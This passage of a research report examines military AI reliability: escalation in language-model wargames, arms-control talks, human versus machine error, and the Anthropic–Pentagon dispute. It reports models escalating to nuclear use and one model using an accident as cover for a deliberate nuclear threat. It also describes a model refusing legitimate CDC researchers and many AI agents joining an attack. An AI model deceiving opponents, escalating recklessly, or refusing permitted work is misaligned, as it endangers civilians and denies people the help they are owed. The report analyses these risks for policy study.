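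In 1960 and 1983, officers rejected false warnings because of other things they knew. *Out of the Loop Again* raises the possibility that the next person to receive such a warning will simply trust the machine.

How much an officer should trust an alarm also depends on the political situation. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one night in 10,000. The figures below are again invented.

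| Situation | Chance of an attack that night | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 1 in 10 million | 1 night in 10,000 | about 0.1% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 night in 10,000 | about 91% |
| Crisis with unusual activity | 1 in 1,000 | 1 night in 1,000 | about 50% |

The last row is the dangerous case because a crisis brings more exercises, troop movements and jamming than the system encountered in peacetime, so the false alarm rate may rise just as leaders become more willing to believe an alarm. They would still assume that an alarm was 91 percent likely to be real, because nobody could have measured the new rate.

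Some states might want to automate the launch itself. A "dead hand" is a system that retaliates if an attack has killed the country's leaders, and the Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated one called Perimeter. CNAS explains that such a system can make leaders more patient, because if they are sure of retaliation, they don't have to launch on an ambiguous warning. Banning such systems could therefore increase the pressure at the third step. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the dead hand never errs in detecting an attack. If it launched in error, no one could stop it at a later step.

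### A wargame with human players

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame with 214 national security experts that centered on a misfire by an AI weapon. The experts formed 48 teams and advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where a US carrier group faced many small vessels of the Chinese maritime militia.

In the first move, each team set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told some teams the weapon was accurate and others that it was less accurate, and they varied how well the crew knew it. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had killed or injured Chinese militia members. Each team then planned a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

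China's attitude affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. If that is right, experts set the rules for a weapon without much regard for its reliability, which is worrying for the first step. However, with about 24 teams on each side of the comparison, the game could have missed any effect that wasn't fairly large.

The game also cannot show whether a government whose citizens have just died would believe that the weapon had misfired, because all the players belonged to the side that made the mistake and a script determined China's reaction. A better test would have people play the side that was hit, with some facing an autonomous weapon and others a human gunner.

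Lamparth and colleagues gave the same game to three older language models. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices.

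### Wargames played by language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight nations, all played by copies of one language model, over 14 days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, ten times each, and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

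All five models escalated at the start, even in the neutral scenario, which contained no conflict, and none showed a statistically significant fall in its escalation score later. GPT-3.5 was the most erratic of the models with safety training. Its average score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26, and about 0.2 percent of its actions there were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 percent of its actions.

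These models date from 2023, and the study is now mainly useful as a starting point. Rivera and colleagues call it a proof of concept. One possible explanation they offer is that scholars of international relations write far more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, so the models may have learned from a lopsided collection of texts.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closest to this subject because its game includes accidents. In 21 two-sided games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led a fictional nuclear power 14 times. Both sides moved simultaneously, and each announced an intention that it did not have to follow. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace that action with one up to three rungs higher on a ladder of 30 options. Only the side whose action was replaced learned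 that it was an accident.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 14 percent for GPT-5.2 represents two games, and both reached strategic nuclear war by accident. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the game escalated each choice to strategic nuclear war. Some of Payne's footnotes wrongly say that the model chose that outcome. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. Two of the three strategic nuclear wars therefore came from accidents, but in both, GPT-5.2 had already climbed close to the top of the escalation ladder. An accident of three rungs near the bottom would have had a much smaller effect.

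The accidents also show a weakness in the fourth step, because the side that knows the truth may have a reason to keep quiet. After one of its own accidents, Claude reasoned that the opponent might see it as part of a calculated strategy, and that this gave Claude cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

Time pressure seems to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain all of the difference.

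The rules of the games help explain two other results from this study. An accident occurred in 86 percent of the games, largely because each nuclear-level action carried a 10 percent chance of one. The models took at least 268 such actions, or about 13 a game, and at that rate three games in four would contain an accident. No model ever made a concession. The rules punished concessions by giving the more forceful side territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, though leaders who make concessions in a real crisis can lose territory too.

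Jensen and colleagues gave up some realism to get a larger sample. They put 151 short scenarios to eight models from American and Chinese companies, with different countries in the lead role, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose not to escalate in 58 percent of answers, more than any other model, but it also chose actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent, which a buyer who looked only at its average restraint would miss.

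When the researchers put the same question to the same model five times, with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Some of this variation arose because the researchers ran the models with a good deal of randomness. Even so, a model is a poor adviser if its advice on nuclear threats changes when someone asks again, and a government that asked only once would not notice the inconsistency.

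Simulated crises are useful for comparing models and finding what changes their choices, such as a deadline or a different country in the lead role. They can't show how likely a war is. Models in a game don't fear for their families. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models (2025)* argues that speed and a lack of emotion, often considered strengths of AI, may be weaknesses in a crisis. The experiments also leave out the most likely arrangement, in which a human leader reads an assessment that a model helped to write. That leader might correct the model's errors or give them more authority.

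### What states have agreed so far

Most international agreements on military AI focus on preventing the initial error. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls for testing, trained operators and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not, and it is not binding. It could make an error less likely, but it does not help a government that sees an unknown drone crossing its border.

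The talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva also concern the first step. On 21 November 2026, a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members, gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on such weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution that called for negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any one of the three could block the plan. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, any deal is likely to be limited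 to what every member will accept.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which would directly address the problem this report describes. But even a strong weapons treaty would probably not cover either example above, because the border drone is unarmed and the software that led to the boarding only produces a report.

In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment rules out the most direct way a faulty machine could cause a nuclear launch, which is by ordering one itself. A state that never wanted automated launches would gain little by breaking the promise, so it is easy to make and fairly believable. However, a false warning could still reach the human who decides.

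The second step has received less attention. CNAS proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships that met on the open sea. States would agree how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near one another, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and set up a channel for questions. Outsiders could check whether a drone kept its distance without seeing its code, which is a great advantage. If a drone broke the rules, its owner would have to explain whether this was a fault or a deliberate provocation.

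CNAS considers a rule that autonomous systems fire only if fired upon. If every country adopted it, the result could be stable, but only if the systems can tell when they are under fire. A system that mistook a flare for a shot would fire without having been attacked. The other side's system, now really under fire, would follow the rule correctly and fire back. CNAS also suggests keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas, which would give the border drone the wide margin it needs. Unfortunately, this matters most where states disagree about the border.

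Earlier agreements of this kind have a mixed record, but even an agreement that fails to prevent an incident can limit it. China and the United States signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. China and India clashed on their border in 2020 despite several agreements. Both sides mostly avoided firearms, as those agreements required, and this probably saved lives.

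States at least say they want confidence-building measures for AI. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* draws on a workshop and a survey in which UNIDIR consulted governments. She notes that states with very different aims support the idea, each in line with its own aims. Pakistan regards the measures as a complement to binding rules, not a substitute for them, while Britain has argued that a treaty could not serve the same purpose. She also found that states had not yet discussed in any depth what the measures would contain. Meetings such as the UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026 can help, if only because officials who use the same words for a malfunction will find it easier to believe each other later.

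The most relevant measure for the fourth step is the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced in September 2026 after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, as Axios reported. If the channel reaches military officers at any hour, one side could use it to say within minutes that a drone is lost and unarmed. That side would first have to find out what its system had done, which took OpenAI a week after the attack on Hugging Face, and then be willing to disclose it. India and Pakistan already had a hotline when the Indian missile went astray in 2022, but India still took two days to explain publicly what had happened.

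## Do these systems fail more dangerously than people?

India dismissed three air force officers after concluding that their departures from procedure had caused its stray missile launch in 2022. People also misjudge unfamiliar situations, so a machine's failures alone are not a reason to prefer a person. A fair comparison is between what the machine did and what real people would have done in the same circumstances.

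### Iran Air 655 and the idealised soldier

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis air-defence system tracked the airliner correctly, recording a steady climb and a civilian transponder code. But the crew identified it as an F-14 fighter and told the captain it was descending towards the ship. He had a few minutes to decide. The ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on Iran Air flight 655.

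The US Navy's investigation concluded that stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. The crew had one misleading reading, a military transponder code that probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The displays also showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. But most of the data was right, and the crew interpreted it to fit the attack they expected.

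A simple program that compared successive altitude readings might have saved the airliner. But Aegis might still have fired if the decision had been automated. The Tornado was lost in 2003 because the Patriot system's software misidentified it and the Patriot crew trusted the identification.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably does what he has decided to do. Decades of psychological research show that real people are quite different, especially in combat. Heller also thinks that critics put too much faith in compassion, because stress and anger do more harm in war than compassion does good. He thinks it is only a matter of time before autonomous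 weapons obey the laws of war better than soldiers ever have.

Good evidence supports Heller's claims about people, and the Vincennes case fits them well. His claims about machines are a forecast. They rely on sensors and AI improving rapidly, but better performance in familiar conditions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Comparing real soldiers with an idealised machine that never leaves its operating conditions would be just as unfair. In the published comparison between Maven and human analysts, the analysts made far fewer mistakes.

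### When a machine may be the only option

When the enemy jams a drone's radio link, a person can't approve its attack, so the drone must either continue on its own or abort. ARI, which wants legal limits on autonomous weapons, still regards jamming as the strongest military argument for taking people out of the decision. The need for autonomy is real, but it is often limited to the last stretch of an attack, as with most Ukrainian drones that use AI.

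Delay also kills people, although its victims are harder to count. A ship's gun that waits for approval may let a missile through. A recognition system that spends another year in testing can't warn a patrol about an ambush it would have spotted. ARI points out that a modern headquarters receives far more sensor data than its staff could look through, so without software much of it goes unread.

Rivals are adopting the technology. Heller notes that the United States spent $18 billion on research into uncrewed systems between 2016 and 2020, and Russia appears to have used drones that choose their own targets. The claim that the side that adopts faster will win is an inference, though it may well be true if the machines work. If they are brittle, the faster side may end up with a large stock of weapons that fail the first time something unexpected happens. No war has yet tested which effect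 is larger.

### How machine errors differ

The case against machines depends more on how they err than on how often. For instance, many units can make the same error. This happened when the computers on eight F-22s failed at the international date line and, in a different way, when hundreds of OpenAI agents joined one attack. But there seems to be no public record of many autonomous weapons making the same wrong attack at once, so that danger remains an inference, though a reasonable one.

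Human errors are, at least sometimes, more varied. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate near the Vincennes, was following the same airliner and judged it was not a threat. But people's errors aren't independent either, since most people share the biases that Heller describes.

Machines also err fast. Automated trading programs and AI agents have both done damage before anyone intervened. For weapons the evidence is thinner.

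The evidence is better that machines make errors people find strange. Image-recognition networks have identified animals in pictures that look like static, and a system built to detect people missed Marines who were somersaulting. Such errors are harder to foresee than human ones because nobody can predict them by asking what a tired or frightened person would do.

A machine that errs differently from people is more useful alongside them, though, because each can catch what the other misses. Suppose a person and a machine each miss 10 percent of ambushes. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of ambushes will get past both. If they struggle with the same cases, as many as 10 percent could. The benefit depends on the two judging separately, without automation bias leading the person to copy the machine.

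Responsibility is mainly a legal question that experiments can't settle. If a trained model leads a weapon to attack an ambulance, the operator, the commander, the developer and the official who approved the weapon can each blame the others. Heller thinks critics greatly overstate this gap in responsibility. He argues that the weapon decides nothing, because people have already decided what kinds of person and object it will attack. His argument is convincing for a rule that somebody wrote, such as Patriot's limits for recognising missiles, but less convincing for a trained model, which can classify a pipe on a trailer as a launcher without anyone having decided that it should.

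But Heller is right that a human decision doesn't guarantee accountability. The Navy disciplined nobody for shooting down Iran Air 655. In 1996 the United States agreed to compensate the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

### Two fleets with the same average error

Suppose two countries each fly 100 border patrols a day, and each patrol has a 1 percent chance of straying across the border, so both countries average one crossing a day. One country uses human pilots, who get lost independently. The other uses drones with identical software. The software works perfectly on 99 days in 100, but on the other day an unusual haze causes all 100 drones to cross.

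| | Pilots, who err separately | Drones, which err together |
|---|---|---|
| Average crossings per year | 365 | 365 |
| Days with at least one crossing | about 231 a year | about 4 a year |
| Days with ten or more crossings | about one in 36,000 years | about 4 a year |
| Chance of no crossings in a 70-day trial | practically zero | about 49% |

Which fleet is more dangerous depends on how the neighbour reacts. If it only protests about each stray aircraft, the two fleets are about equally dangerous. If it ignores single aircraft but treats ten at once as an invasion, the drones are far more dangerous. If a single crossing could start a war, the pilots are more dangerous, because they cross on most days and the drones on only about four days a year. Simultaneous failure is therefore the greater danger whenever harm grows faster than the number of errors, but not in every case.

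The drones are also harder to test. After 70 clean days, their developers would have 7,000 flights without a failure. If they wrongly treated the flights as independent, they would conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was below about 1 in 2,300, when it is really 1 in 100. But once the haze has caused one bad day, a single correction might fix every drone, while retraining 100 pilots would take longer.

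Real fleets fall between these extremes. If n aircraft each stray with probability p, and the correlation between any two aircraft's errors is ρ, the variance of the number of crossings in a day is

$$\mathrm{Var} = n\,p\,(1-p)\,[\,1+(n-1)\rho\,]$$

The standard deviation is about 1 for the pilots, whose errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and about 10 for the drones, whose errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). A correlation of 0.1 is enough to raise it from 1 to 3.3. Armies rarely publish average error rates for their AI, and they publish correlations even less often.

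Average error rates also don't show how much people use a system. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but lets an air force carry out ten times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes rises fivefold. A lower error rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean fewer deaths, though some of the extra strikes may be worth it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over reliability and control led to an open break between the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions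 but not those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons on 26 February in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power autonomous weapons today. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and accepted that they might prove critical for national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

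Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied the next day that the department must have "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". At a meeting three days earlier, he had called the company's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them.

Amodei and Hegseth were largely arguing about different questions. Amodei was writing partly about what the models can do, and Hegseth about who decides how to use them. Someone could consistently believe both that the models aren't ready and that a supplier should not have the final say on how they are used.

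The Pentagon's own worry about reliability was that a model would do too little. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, says that officials feared a loss of life if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Their evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Still, a refusal in battle could be as deadly as a wrong attack, so testers should look for both.

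On the narrower question, Anthropic's claim has fair support. Its models did badly against camouflaged vehicles in its own simulations, and one of the newest repeatedly marked a school as a target in the Vals tests. But these results concern general-purpose models and don't show that a ship's gun with a narrow job is unreliable. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its reputation for caution, though in this case caution lost it government work. The Pentagon does not seem to have published any test showing that the models are ready.

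The courts have ruled on procurement law and free speech, not on whether the models are reliable enough for weapons. Hegseth had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. In August the California court set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. It noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held, contrary to the dissenting judge, that the law did not require a bad motive.

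Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, but as of late November no decision seems to be public.

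The exclusion stands for now. In a television interview on 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He said the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two restrictions in the court's account.

The Pentagon refused Anthropic's terms, but OpenAI also sets limits. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That summary does not give the exact wording, which could matter a great deal because Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on the wording of their contract.

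### Speed and conditions

The Pentagon's position reflects Hegseth's view that delay is the bigger risk. He wants the armed forces to adopt AI at "wartime speed", a push that ARI traces across two administrations. The argument is sound when delay would leave soldiers without a tool that mostly works and whose failures they can survive. It is weaker for a weapon whose first serious failure could kill civilians in another country.

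ARI thinks Congress must act soon because military programmes gain supporters and armed forces come to depend on equipment once they have it. ARI proposes a law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could get waivers, and defences that must react immediately would be exempt.

Five seconds is enough time for a person to stop an attack they already doubt, but not to find out whether the doubt is justified. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute and the captain of the Vincennes had longer, and both still fired at the wrong aircraft. The rule also wouldn't help with a jammed drone, because its operator can't intervene at all. The rule's effect would therefore depend largely on how easily commanders got waivers.

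ARI's other proposal looks more useful. Before the Pentagon awarded a contract, the developer would have to show that the system met certain standards, including ones for robustness and human oversight. The developer would also have to supply a standard document listing the tests, the training data, the suitable uses and the known ways the system fails. Users would learn about those weaknesses, but not about any that nobody has found.

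The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which more than 200 groups support, wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control", although states disagree about what that phrase requires. Heller would replace it with "meaningful human certification", which relies more on people approving the weapon beforehand than on someone supervising each attack. Certification is better suited to a drone whose communications are jammed, but it depends on how well the certifiers predict where the drone will fly.

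### Distrust after an accident

An accident can also make people trust a system too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published forecasting experiments in 2015 in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Those were civilian tasks with small stakes, and soldiers who have lost friends to a machine's mistake may react more strongly.

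Suppose an automatic gun stops 95 of every 100 drones that attack a base, and a crew that aims by hand stops 70. The gun fires at a friendly helicopter, and the commander switches it off for good. Of the next 100 drones, about 25 more will get through than if the gun had stayed on. Few people will blame the accident for this, because nobody can tell which drones the gun would have stopped.

Something similar could have happened in 2003, when Patriot units lost their authority to fire after the second mistaken shootdown. The decision was reasonable, because few Iraqi missiles were coming and two allied aircraft had already been lost. If Iraq had kept firing, it might have led to many deaths on the ground. The captain of USS John S. McCain ran the ship's navigation in backup mode before its 2017 collision, which was another kind of disuse.

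Pausing every unit after one failure makes more sense for systems with identical software than for people. One pilot getting lost is weak evidence about the other pilots, so nobody would ground the whole air force. But if one gun misidentifies a helicopter, every gun with the same software may do so, and a commander has good reason to pause them all until engineers find the cause. If the cause turns out to be, say, a type of helicopter that flies only near the coast, the commander can resume using the inland guns.
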